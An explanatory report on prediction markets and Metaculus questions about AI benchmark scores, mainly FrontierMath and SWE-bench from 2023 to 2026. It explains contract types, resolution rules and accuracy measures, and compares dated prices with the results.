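# Prediction markets on AI benchmark scores: the record of resolved contracts, 2023 to 2026

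## What is a market on a benchmark score, and what can its price show?

In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a future event, such as an election. Since 2023, some of these contracts have been about benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage of questions answered correctly. A typical contract pays if some model scores at least 50% on a named mathematics test before the end of the year. People trade on such questions on Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, while forecasters on Metaculus answer the same kind of question without trading. Three tests recur: FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems; SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic examination.

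These markets produce numbers with dates attached, unlike most talk about the pace of AI. If a contract cost 20 cents in March and a model passed the target score in October, anyone can compare the price with the result. The conclusions they can draw depend on the contract's exact terms and on how many similar contracts there are.

### Contracts and prices

The simplest form is the threshold contract, a yes-or-no contract on whether a model will reach at least a stated score on a named test by a stated date. A YES share pays 1 if that happens and nothing otherwise, and a NO share does the reverse. In an example from Manifold's guide for new users, YES costs 0.50 and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%. She expects a YES share to pay 0.60 on average, so she expects to gain 0.10 a share. In general, a buyer who believes the probability is q and pays p expects to gain q − p a share. Her buying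 pushes the price up, and people who think the chance is lower push it down by buying NO. People read the price at which it settles as the market's probability.

A contract's detailed terms matter as much as its threshold. Manifold's *Will any AI model score >80% on Epoch's Frontier Math Benchmark* required a score above 80% at some point in 2025, on the full test, in a single run and without human help. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, had to report or acknowledge the score. This made Epoch AI the contract's resolution source, meaning the page, leaderboard or body whose information decides the outcome. The resolution is the decision itself, after which the contract pays. A similar contract, Manifold's *Will an AI score over 80% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, resolved NO on 1 January 2026. A version with a lower threshold, Manifold's *Will an AI score over 30%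 on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025*, resolved YES. Together, the two resolutions put the year's best accepted score above 30% and no higher than 80%.

A bucket market splits the possible scores into ranges, and shares in the range that contains the final best score pay out. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had six ranges, and on 29 October 2025 their prices added up to 100%. The right-hand column of the table below is a running total of the prices, starting from the bottom row.

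| Range of the best score | Price on 29 October 2025 | Implied chance of at least the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 57% | 100% |
| 35–40% | 16% | 43% |
| 40–45% | 9% | 27% |
| 45–50% | 8% | 18% |
| 50–65% | 5% | 10% |
| 65–100% | 5% | 5% |

So a bucket market contains a threshold contract for each boundary between its ranges. In this market, a score exactly on a boundary counted for the higher range. The resolution source was AI Digest, which had asked the same question in a forecasting survey, rather than Epoch AI. The rules excluded pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, on the grounds that a mathematician has to commit to one answer. They also capped computing power at what a human expert's wages for the same task would buy. Manifold had opened the market to replace an earlier one with the same title whose ranges had proved too low. It preferred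 to replace ranges as scores rose, because starting with twenty ranges would have spread the available funds too thinly.

The conversion also runs the other way, from thresholds to ranges. Take three contracts on the same test with the same closing date, at invented prices: 0.70 for at least 40%, 0.45 for at least 50% and 0.20 for at least 60%. Any score that reaches 50% has also reached 40%, so the chance of landing between them is the difference between the two prices:

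P(40 ≤ score < 50) = P(score ≥ 40) − P(score ≥ 50) = 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25

The same subtraction gives 0.25 for the range from 50% to just under 60%. The remaining values are 0.20 for 60% or more and 0.30 for under 40%, and all four add up to 1.

Prices must fall as the threshold rises, or someone can make money without knowing anything about AI. If the 40% contract cost 0.42 and the 50% contract 0.45, a trader could buy YES on the first for 0.42 and NO on the second for 0.55, spending 0.97 in total. The NO share pays 1 if the score is under 40%, the YES share pays 1 if it is 50% or more, and both pay 1 if it is in between. Traders who notice this will buy until the gap closes, at least where there is enough money in the market to make the trade worthwhile.

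All this assumes that the contracts differ only in their threshold, but their resolution rules often differ too. Accrue, an aggregator that lists contracts from trading venues, carries one called *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?*, whose rules name Epoch AI as the main source but also allow "a consensus of credible reporting". A laboratory's own announcement might satisfy that rule and fail the one that requires Epoch AI's acknowledgement. The difference between the two contracts' prices would then reflect beliefs about what evidence will count as well as beliefs about scores.

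Thin trading and long waits for payout can also pull a price away from what traders believe. When a market has little liquidity, Manifold's term for the funds available to trade against, a single large bet can shift the probability, at least for a while. The wait matters because even a trader who is sure of NO earns only about 5% by buying a share at 0.95 and holding it for a year until it pays 1. That return may not tempt her, so a contract can stay at 5% when nearly everyone would put the chance at 1 or 2%. Manifold reduces this problem by lending users play money against their positions, but small differences between prices near 0% or 100% still deserve little weight.

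### The four venues and who decides

Manifold runs on play money called mana. New users receive 1,000 mana for free and cannot turn mana into cash. Anyone can open a market, and the person who opens it also resolves it, using their own judgement where the criteria leave room. Moderators overturn a resolution only in exceptional cases. They can also effectively cancel a market by resolving it "N/A", which returns everyone's mana. A creator can resolve a market at a percentage between YES and NO if there is good reason to. When a creator has disappeared, Manifold's guidance lets three moderators resolve the market if they all agree that the evidence leans far enough one way; otherwise it resolves to N/A. Manifold manages and resolves some markets itself, including the FrontierMath bucket market. A market can also close without being resolved, which means that trading has stopped but nobody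 has decided the outcome, so the market is not yet evidence of anything.

Play money may not give traders enough reason to forecast carefully. Manifold argues that its users compete for prestige and a sense of progress, and cites sports betting and internal markets at firms such as Google as evidence that play-money prices can forecast. In a March 2025 update to investors, it also claimed that a significant fraction of its active users came from OpenAI, Anthropic and a handful of trading and technology firms. If so, some of the people betting on a benchmark may have known a lot about unreleased models. Both claims come from Manifold itself, and it made the second as part of a pitch.

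For a short time Manifold also offered cash prizes. Under its *Sweepstakes FAQ*, selected markets had a second version on the same page, traded separately in a currency called sweepcash, and eligible US residents could withdraw their winnings as money. Only Manifold's staff could resolve the cash version. The company ended the cash markets in February 2025. It told its investors that usage had been disappointing and that looser regulation now favoured rivals such as Kalshi. A record of outcomes should exclude cash markets that staff resolved because of the shutdown. For example, the cash version of Manifold's *Will Manchester City win the 2024/25 Premier League?* shows as resolved at 1.0% on 12 February, in the middle of the season, while the play-money version continued.

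Polymarket uses real money and settles its markets through a public procedure. Winning tokens pay $1 each and losing tokens pay nothing. Once an outcome seems clear, anyone can propose it by posting a bond, typically $750. The proposal stands unless someone disputes it within two hours by posting a bond of the same size. A first dispute starts a second round, and a second dispute sends the question to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency whose associated system Polymarket uses for settlement. A disputed market takes four to six days in all to settle. Polymarket may publish a clarification of the rules during the process, but it may not change the basic intent of the question. *Mantic Monday*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that voters have reason to be honest because those on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings to those on the winning side. Everyone therefore tries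 to vote with the majority, and the true answer is the one they would naturally expect others to choose. Polymarket can also bundle yes-or-no questions into something like a bucket market, in which exactly one question should resolve YES, as ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes.

Kalshi, also a real-money venue, determines the outcomes of its own markets. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, each contract's terms set out the rules and the source of the information, and Kalshi applies the rules to that information after the contract expires. This takes from an hour to more than twelve hours, depending mostly on when the source publishes. *How Markets Are Settled*, a help page from Underdog, which offers Kalshi's markets to its own customers, identifies the deciding body as Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee. A Kalshi filing with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission,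 the US regulator, describes the payout as a fixed amount to the holder of one side and nothing to the holder of the other.

Who gets paid can depend on how literally a venue reads its rules. Astral Codex Ten describes a Kalshi market on the size of the television audience for the 2025 Oscars. The market was to resolve when a major news source published the figure. The New York Times published one number within minutes and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi paid out on the first. Markets on benchmark scores can have the same problem, because a laboratory and an independent tester often publish different numbers for the same model.

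Metaculus has no shares or prices. Its users state probabilities directly, and Metaculus combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus says it resembles a prediction market but isn't one. Forecasters earn scores for accuracy and, in some tournaments, prize money. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and its guidelines bar question writers from giving that power to themselves or anyone else in the community. Besides Yes and No, administrators can resolve a question as Ambiguous, when nobody can establish the facts, or Annulled, when the facts are clear but an assumption of the question no longer holds. Neither counts towards anyone's score. Because users don't trade, nobody can make a riskless profit by correcting inconsistent forecasts, so the medians for mutually exclusive outcomes need not add up to 100%.

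### The three tests

FrontierMath consists of original problems written by mathematicians, most of them unpublished. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* grades them by difficulty. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. After Epoch AI added Tier 4, the version behind the 2025 contracts had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. After faulty problems were corrected in June 2026, the numbers are 295 and 43, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Contracts that mention only "FrontierMath" can leave it unclear which tiers they cover.

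To answer a FrontierMath problem, a model writes a small Python function that returns the result, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. It can reason and run code first, using up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The function must finish within 30 seconds. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong or missing one earns 0, with no partial credit for reasoning. Epoch AI runs the test itself, on the problems it keeps private. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which traders had reason to consider whenever OpenAI announced its own score.

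The fewer problems a set has, the more a single solution can affect whether a score crosses a threshold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* counts two of the 43 Tier 4 problems in the current version as public, which leaves 41 for scoring, so each problem moves the result by 2.4 percentage points. In Tiers 1–3, one problem moves it by about a third of a point. One lucky solution can therefore decide a Tier 4 contract. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also lists FrontierMath Erdős, a separate collection of 68 unsolved problems. It has shared the FrontierMath name since September 2026 and has no bearing on the earlier contracts.

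SWE-bench tests programming. According to its official site, the original set has 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a report of a fault or a missing feature, filed on the code-sharing site GitHub. SWE-bench and OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks, in August 2024, after 93 software developers had checked tasks for clear descriptions and fair tests. Three developers checked each task. Most contracts loosely described as SWE-bench contracts concern this subset, and a score on one set is a poor guide to the score on the other.

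Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the procedure. The model receives the project's code and the text of the issue, finds the fault and edits the files. The task counts as solved if the altered code passes automatic checks called unit tests, which the model may not change. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, which the official site labels "% Resolved", though this has nothing to do with a market resolving. Several parties run the test in slightly different ways. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI used 477 for its model GPT-5. Scores depend more on the scaffold, which is the software around a model during the test, including its tools, prompts, retries and limits. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, the same models' scores rose significantly. Epoch AI now labels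 the benchmark "Flawed".

Humanity's Last Exam is closest to an ordinary examination. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions, some with images, across dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised the project. Every question is either multiple-choice or asks for a short answer that a computer can grade against a known solution, and the writers aimed for questions that a quick internet search would not answer. A model gets credit for matching the known answer, even if that answer is wrong.

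### Why one outcome settles little

On 15 March 2025, fourteen forecasters answered the Metaculus question *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025), which covered the two months to 15 May. Their combined forecast was 18%, and the question resolved No. That outcome is little evidence of whether 18% was a good forecast. A No had a 98% chance under a forecast of 2% and an 82% chance under a forecast of 18%, so it favours the 2% forecast by a factor of only 1.2. A Yes would have been more informative, but it would not have proved the 18% forecast wrong either, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

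If ten unrelated contracts each stood at 10% and five of them paid, the prices would be very hard to defend, because with accurate prices five or more would pay in only about one in 600 such sets. This calculation assumes the contracts are unrelated, and benchmark contracts seldom are. Contracts at 40, 50 and 60% on one test all depend on the same final score. Contracts on different tests depend on the same few model releases, so one strong model can cause a dozen of them to resolve YES in a week. Thirty resolved contracts may provide no more evidence than five or six independent ones.

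A price's accuracy also depends on when it is read. An hour before resolution, when the score is already public, almost every price is accurate. A fair comparison needs dated prices, meaning prices on a stated day before resolution, and they should all be taken the same length of time before resolution, such as two months.

### Measuring accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, take a group of n contracts with similar prices, write o = 1 for each that resolved YES and o = 0 for each that resolved NO, and compare the averages:

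gap = (o₁ + … + oₙ)/n − (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n

Suppose twenty contracts were priced at 30%, so six should pay out. If eleven do, the gap is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, and the prices were 25 points too low. A negative gap means they were too high. Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe a true probability, so the claim must refer to a comparison of this kind. The figure covers the whole site, which could be well calibrated across thousands of questions on every subject but poorly calibrated on a few dozen about AI.

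Calibration alone is also too easy. If 30% of all benchmark contracts pay, someone who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anybody. The Brier score deals with this by squaring the distance between each probability and its outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 each time, and the person who always says 30% averages 0.21. For the three invented contracts, we can suppose that the final best benchmark score was 52%.

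| Contract | Price p | Outcome o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40% | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| At least 50% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.3025 |
| At least 60% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Average | | | 0.144 |

The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q. The second does not depend on her forecast, so even a perfect forecast of a 50% event scores 0.25, and a bad score on one contract may reflect an uncertain event more than a poor forecaster.

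For bucket markets the plain Brier score has a blind spot: it ignores the order of the ranges. The ranked probability score repairs this by working with running totals. With K ranges in ascending order, let Fₖ be the total probability on the lowest k ranges, and let Oₖ be 1 if the result fell in one of those ranges and 0 if it fell higher. Then:

RPS = [(F₁ − O₁)² + … + (Fₖ₋₁ − Oₖ₋₁)²] / (K − 1), with k = K in the last term

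A lower score is again better. Some writers leave out the division by K − 1, so scores from different sources may not be directly comparable.

Suppose the result is again 52%, and two forecasters, Anna and Ben, have assigned probabilities to four ranges: under 40%, 40–50%, 50–60%, and 60% or more. Both gave the correct range 20% and the top range 10%. Anna put 60% on the range just below the correct one and 10% on the lowest, while Ben put 10% on the range just below and 60% on the lowest. A Brier score summed over the four ranges is 1.02 for each of them. A score based on running totals differs. Anna's totals are 0.10, 0.70 and 0.90 against outcomes of 0, 0 and 1, which gives (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.01)/3 = 0.17. Ben's are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, which gives (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.01)/3 = 0.29. Anna's score is lower, and therefore better, because her favored range was one away from the correct one and Ben's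 was two away.

The formula gives 0.144 for the four ranges implied by the invented contracts at 40, 50 and 60%, the same as the average in the table. They match because each running total is one minus the price of a threshold contract, so this form of the ranked probability score is the average Brier score of the thresholds that separate the ranges. Scores for a bucket market and a ladder of threshold contracts are therefore comparable, provided that both had the same rules and their prices come from the same day.

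## How well did markets forecast FrontierMath scores?

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath in late 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. Within weeks, traders on Manifold were betting on whether a model would score above 85%.

### Before and after o3

Matthew Barnett opened the Manifold market *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* It resolves YES if someone credibly reports an average score above 85% for any fully automated method before the deadline. Blog posts, preprints and papers all count, and Barnett decides whether a result is valid. A trader called Bayesian copied the contract and moved the deadline forward a year.

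The copy, Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?*, has the better price record for late 2024. It stood at 31% on 30 November and 29% on 16 December. Those were high odds for a climb in scores from 2% to 85% in two years, but only 49 traders had taken part, trading 14,000 mana in total. One of them had offered to buy 25,000 mana of YES at 30%, which was more than all the trading so far.

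On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* collected reactions from people who followed AI closely. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, wrote that the results were much better than his team had expected so soon after releasing the test. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, said he had expected this level of performance to take more than a year.

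Prices also rose. A later copy of the 2027 contract's page on Manifold shows that a standing order to buy NO at 53% partly filled at some point between mid-December 2024 and mid-September 2025. Such an order fills only when the price of YES reaches 53%, so the contract had risen at least 24 points from its December price. Barnett's contract, which ran a year longer, stood at 72% on 21 April 2025, according to the related questions listed on Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark* (SOTA means state of the art). By 12 July, its price on Manifold had fallen to 58%.

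Manifold also had to replace its first bucket market for the end of 2025 because of the announcement. That market put all scores from 30% to 100% in a single range, and on 18 January 2025 that range was trading at 89% in Manifold's cash version.

Traders did not even agree on what o3 had scored for the purposes of this market. OpenAI's chart showed two results, about 8% and about 25%, and the higher one had used so much more computing power that it might have broken the market's cap, which was tied to human wages. Eric Neyman, one of the traders, guessed that o3's score should count as somewhere between 5% and 10%. Eli Lifland, who judged the question for AI Digest, tried to work it out on Manifold. He estimated these costs per problem:

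| | At a score of 8% | At a score of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| o3, first estimate | $20 | $10,000 |
| o3, revised estimate | $7 | $1,200 |
| Human | $200 | $1,000 |

On the first estimate, a human costs ten times as much as o3 at a score of 8% and a tenth as much at 25%. On a logarithmic scale, the two costs cross halfway between those scores, so Lifland put the countable score at roughly 16%, which he called a low-confidence guess. He then decided he had probably misread an Epoch AI employee's remark about the cost of the test. On the revised figures, a human is only slightly cheaper than o3 at 25%, so the costs cross at about 24%. A trader forecasting the year-end score could therefore start from 8%, 16% or 24%, depending on an accounting question that only OpenAI could settle.

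*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written before the public could try o3, argued that a good FrontierMath score showed less about mathematical ability than people had assumed. It pointed to a smaller model, o3-mini, which scored 32% with the help of a Python tool. Its author knew of no recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, that o3-mini could solve. The point about the Olympiad did not hold for long, because later in 2025 traders on Manifold were discussing general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google that had reached gold-medal standard there. Contracts pay according to the score, regardless of how well it measures mathematical ability.

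Traders in Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* bet on the score OpenAI would claim for o3 after its release, with the highest figure counting if there were several. The market resolved on 14 May 2025 to the lowest range on offer, less than 30%, the same range o3 had been in when it was announced five months earlier.

### The end-2025 market: first too high, then too low

The replacement bucket market had narrower ranges for high scores. The available prices come from the cash version on 12 February 2025, the day Manifold shut it down, and from the play-money version on 29 October 2025.

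| Range of the best score | Manifold, cash, 12 February 2025 | Manifold, play money, 29 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–35% | 6% | 57% |
| 35–40% | 9% | 16% |
| 40–45% | 12% | 9% |
| 45–50% | 15% | 8% |
| 50–65% | 21% | 5% |
| 65–100% | 38% | 5% |

The February prices add up to 101% because of rounding. Their median is roughly 56%, assuming the probability is spread evenly within each range. Only 14 people had traded in the cash version, compared with 113 in the play-money version by October, so part of the difference between the columns may come from who was trading. But the February estimate was not unusual for its time. On 22 February, 15 forecasters answering the same question on Metaculus had a median of 65.7%, and the middle half of their distribution ran from 52% to 78.5%.

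The implied chance of a best score of at least 40% then fell from 86% in February to 73% on 12 July and 27% in October. The July figure comes from a separate bucket market, Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?*, which had looser rules. It allowed systems to run for a week or more and left the validity of a score to "a rough consensus of AI experts". Even so, the fall from 73% to 27% in three and a half months is too large to be explained by the difference in wording.

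Traders had reasons to be pessimistic in October. On the 17th, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that the best single run it had seen solved 29% of the problems, and that 57% had been solved by at least one model on at least one run. On Manifold, one trader took the article to mean that a score of 70% might need only more resources, with no new capabilities. Another replied that 70% was an upper bound and that 57% was the real figure for all the runs combined. Neither figure could count toward the market, because its rules didn't allow picking the best of many attempts. Counting the 32% that OpenAI had claimed for o3-mini, the best score was still eight points short of 40% with nine weeks left.

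A few traders expected a late jump. Another trader asked one of them whether they knew something, and they said they had only a vague intuition about an OpenAI model at the end of the year that would use a lot of computing time. On 6 December, traders on Manifold asked why the prices in *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* differed so much from those of another contract on reaching 40%. Someone also mentioned that an OpenAI agent had scored 49% with 16 tries, a pass@k result.

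The late jump came that month, when OpenAI reported in its post on GPT-5.2 for science and mathematics that GPT-5.2 Thinking had solved a record 40.3% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. AI Digest's final figure was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, and the median forecast in AI Digest's own survey was 40%. Lifland had written under the first version of the market on Manifold that he believed Manifold was deferring completely to AI Digest, so the 40–45% range should have paid. Epoch AI's article confirms AI Digest's final score but not the payout.

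The range that contained the result cost 12 cents in February and 9 cents in October. Most of the money was on higher scores in February and on lower ones in October. The ranked probability score, where lower is better, was 0.21 for the February prices and 0.18 for the October prices. Putting the same probability on each of the six ranges would have scored 0.11, though that would have been lucky, because the result fell near the middle of the list. Even so, the October traders scored barely better than the February traders, despite having eight more months of information and forecasting only two months ahead.

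The October traders also missed only narrowly. Three fewer correct answers would have put the year-end score in the 35–40% range, to which they gave a 16% chance. In February, the range traders thought most likely started 24 points above the result. Metaculus forecasters also lowered their estimates over the year, and a later copy of the Metaculus question shows an estimate of 42.4% from 22 forecasters. That estimate is undated and may already reflect the news about GPT-5.2.

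### The 80% and 90% contracts for 2025

The threshold contracts for the same year show traders' early optimism more plainly, because the thresholds were about twice the best score anyone achieved. Before April, on Manifold's contract for a score above 80% in 2025, the trader Bayesian was buying YES at 36%, and others were posting orders for thousands of mana of NO at 35% and 40%.

The exchange around those orders on Manifold shows how prices on one venue can influence another. Bayesian explained that a Polymarket contract on a similar question had given them confidence. That contract required a score of 90%, and Bayesian reasoned that 80% had to be much easier. They estimated that about 10% of FrontierMath's problems had a wrong answer or a hidden assumption, so a model would have to solve every sound problem to reach 90%. If Polymarket's traders gave 90% a real chance, a contract requiring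 80% should be priced considerably higher. Timothy Johnson, the trader on the other side, replied that he would call the Polymarket price free money if he traded there. Bayesian's logic was sound, but it relied on the Polymarket price being right.

By 4 April, the 80% contract had dropped to 20% on Manifold. A copy of the Manifold page from 6 June includes a note that the contract still cost more than the 65–100% range in the bucket market, even though any score of 80% or more would also fall in that range. The rules may explain part of this inconsistency, because the bucket market limited spending to achieve a score and the text of the 80% contract didn't. But an 80% score that broke the spending limit was unlikely, and it's more likely that too few people were trading in both markets to bring the prices into line.

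On 12 July, Manifold's *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave 16% to 2025 and 41% to 2026. The 2025 figure was close to that of the other bucket market, which on the same date gave 17% to a score of 75% or more by the end of the year. The 80% contract resolved No, so its Brier score was about 0.13 at a price of 36%, 0.04 at the April price of 20% and a little under 0.03 at the July estimate of 16%. On Metaculus, 293 forecasters took part in *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which also resolved No.

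Polymarket's contract on a 90% score attracted more money. Struct, an aggregator that displays individual Polymarket trades, lists 365 traders and $191,000 in volume. YES last traded at 0.1 to 0.3 cents around the turn of the year. No model had come within 45 points of the threshold by then, so the rules allowed only a NO outcome, although Struct does not show the settlement.

Contracts on 30% for the same year went the other way. They paid YES in the winter of 2025 on the strength of o3-mini's score, one of them on 31 January according to Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*

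### Gemini 3 and the January 2026 contracts

Polymarket next offered a set of contracts on whether any version of Google's Gemini 3 would score at least 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% on FrontierMath by 31 January 2026. The terms were tighter than in the 2025 contract. As Struct records them, the score had to come from Epoch AI's leaderboard for Tiers 1–3, and studies that Epoch AI had left off the leaderboard did not count. But the final sentence of the terms also allowed credible reporting to count, as the 2025 contract had.

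Closing prices suggest that Gemini 3 didn't reach even the lowest threshold, 40%, in which case all four contracts would have resolved NO. Accrue labels *Will Google Gemini 3 score at least 60% on the FrontierMath Benchmark* "resolved", with NO at 100 cents, and shows the other three contracts at 0.0% on the same page. On Struct, the last listed trades in the 40% and 50% contracts put NO at 99.9 cents. Polymarket's own settlement notices would be better evidence than either aggregator, but both aggregators point to NO.

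These markets were large for benchmark betting. Accrue reports a combined volume of $2.0 million for the four contracts. It reports $510,000 for the 40% contract, while Struct reports $613,000, so the two evidently count volume differently. Struct also lists 1,778 traders in that contract, more than fifteen times as many as had traded in Manifold's end-2025 market by late October.

YES on the 60% contract once sold for between a quarter and two-fifths of its full payout, although the family of models it covered finished below 40%. Accrue's list of leading traders in that contract includes one who held YES at 38.3 cents and another who held NO at 73.6 cents, which corresponds to about 26 cents for YES. Individuals paid these prices on unknown days, so the prices cannot go into a calibration table.

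Trading near the deadline was erratic. In a dozen consecutive trades in the 50% contract, most of them under $30, YES sold for between 1.1 and 10.6 cents. One buyer spent $100 on YES at 4.9 cents, perhaps hoping for a late entry on the leaderboard. A price taken from those hours could be off by a factor of ten, depending on the minute. In the overall record, the four contracts count as little more than one observation.

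### 2026: Tier 4 and the higher thresholds

For the following year, Manifold based its bucket market on Tier 4, the research-level problems. The leading score had moved quickly there as well. In early 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, against a previous best of 19% by Gemini 3 Pro. Traders later cited 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. On 9 May 2026, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* had these prices for the end of the year:

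| Range of the best Tier 4 score | Price on 9 May 2026 | Implied chance of at least the lower end |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 1% | 100% |
| 30–40% | 3% | 99% |
| 40–50% | 8% | 96% |
| 50–60% | 15% | 88% |
| 60–70% | 30% | 73% |
| 70–80% | 27% | 43% |
| 80–90% | 12% | 16% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

The 33 traders expected a best score of about 68%, which would have meant solving another 30% of the problems in under eight months. One admitted in the comments that they had probably overreacted to GPT-5.4's results.

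Traders had not reacted enough. On 11 July, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.93% (34 out of 41) on the private problems of the corrected Tier 4 set, the second-highest score on its list. At least two models had therefore reached 80%, two months after traders put the chance of any model doing so by the end of December at 16%. In September, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which would be 40 out of 41.

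Faulty problems in the test may explain part of that miss. In May, traders were pricing scores on the problems before the June corrections, and a model cannot earn credit on a faulty problem by getting the mathematics right. Under the market's rules, if Epoch AI released an updated Tier 4 of comparable difficulty, that version would decide the outcome. A trader who thought 90% was nearly unreachable may therefore have been right about the old problems and still have lost money on the new ones. But faulty problems could hardly explain the whole gap between 68% and 97.6%.

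The market was still open in the 9 May copy and closes on 31 December, so it does not yet count as resolved. Lifland again makes the final decision, and he would have to accept that the new set is comparable and that the winning model cost no more than human mathematicians would. The cost rule is easier to meet with a very high score than it was with o3's 25%. Under the 2026 version, the judge ranks the problems by what a human would charge to solve them. A model that solves N% of the problems gets a budget equal to the human cost of the cheapest N%, plus the cost of the most expensive problem in that group for each problem it fails. A model that solves nearly everything is therefore allowed nearly the full human cost of the hardest problems.

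If Lifland accepts Astra's score, the top range, which traders had priced at 4%, will pay out. The May prices would then have a ranked probability score of 0.29. Equal probabilities on all eight ranges would score only slightly worse, at 0.31, even though an even spread does badly when the result falls at the end of the list, as it would here.

Traders were similarly cautious about Tiers 1–3 in the spring. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 47% on 24 March 2026 and 45% on 19 April. Manifold's copy of Barnett's contract, which requires more than 85% by the same date, was at 35% on 19 April, up from 31% in November 2024 and 33% in September 2025. Over those seventeen months, the best score rose from under 2% to at least 40%, while the time left shrank from 25 months to eight. Traders seem to have treated the two changes as roughly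 cancelling out.

An account that Manifold marks with a robot symbol made the fullest case for NO on the 85% contract. It argued that Epoch AI's analysis showed a limit of around 70% for current designs, and that a model would need a qualitative leap in reasoning to exceed it. But the analysis covered only what the models of October 2025 could solve given many attempts, and Epoch AI described the count of problems solved at least once as a guide to what later models might solve reliably. One of the account's comments correctly gave the record at the time as about 40%, but a later one went back to 29%. The account put the chance of YES at about 20% and kept buying NO.

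Polymarket's prices were in line with Manifold's. On 25 April, Polymarket's contract on a score of at least 90% before 2027 cost 17 cents, according to *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* from Orrery, another aggregator. Across the two venues, prices recorded within a week of each other implied chances of 45%, 35% and 17% for thresholds of 80%, 85% and 90%. The chances fall as the threshold rises, as they should, even though the venues use different currencies. However, the Polymarket contract was thinly traded, with $50.69 of trading in the previous 24 hours and $6,600 available to trade against, according to Orrery.

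None of these three contracts had settled when last seen. The two on Manifold were trading on 19 April, and Struct still listed Polymarket's as active on 12 June, before the summer's scores. The Manifold contracts explicitly cover only the original benchmark, Tiers 1–3, and not Tier 4, so Astra's 97.6% cannot resolve them directly. It makes a YES likely because Tier 4 is harder, but someone still has to report a score on Tiers 1–3.

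Polymarket's contract is less clear because its rules require 90% on "the FrontierMath Exam" without mentioning tiers, although Polymarket's Gemini 3 contracts had named Tiers 1–3. YES holders can argue that Tier 4 is part of FrontierMath and that a model has passed 90% on it, while NO holders can answer that Epoch AI describes Tiers 1–3 as the base set and Tier 4 as an expansion.

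## How well did markets forecast SWE-bench scores?

People began forecasting SWE-bench scores in March 2024, on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* (2024), which covered scores up to the end of the year. In the unassisted category, a model has to work out for itself which files need changing. The median of the 25 forecasts was 30.9%, and the result was 29.38%.

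The median was off by only a point and a half, but it probably dates from the question's last day, 31 December, when anyone could look up the leaderboard. A median from the summer would be a better test. At the start of August, the best agents solved 20% of the tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, so the record rose by almost half in the last five months of the year.

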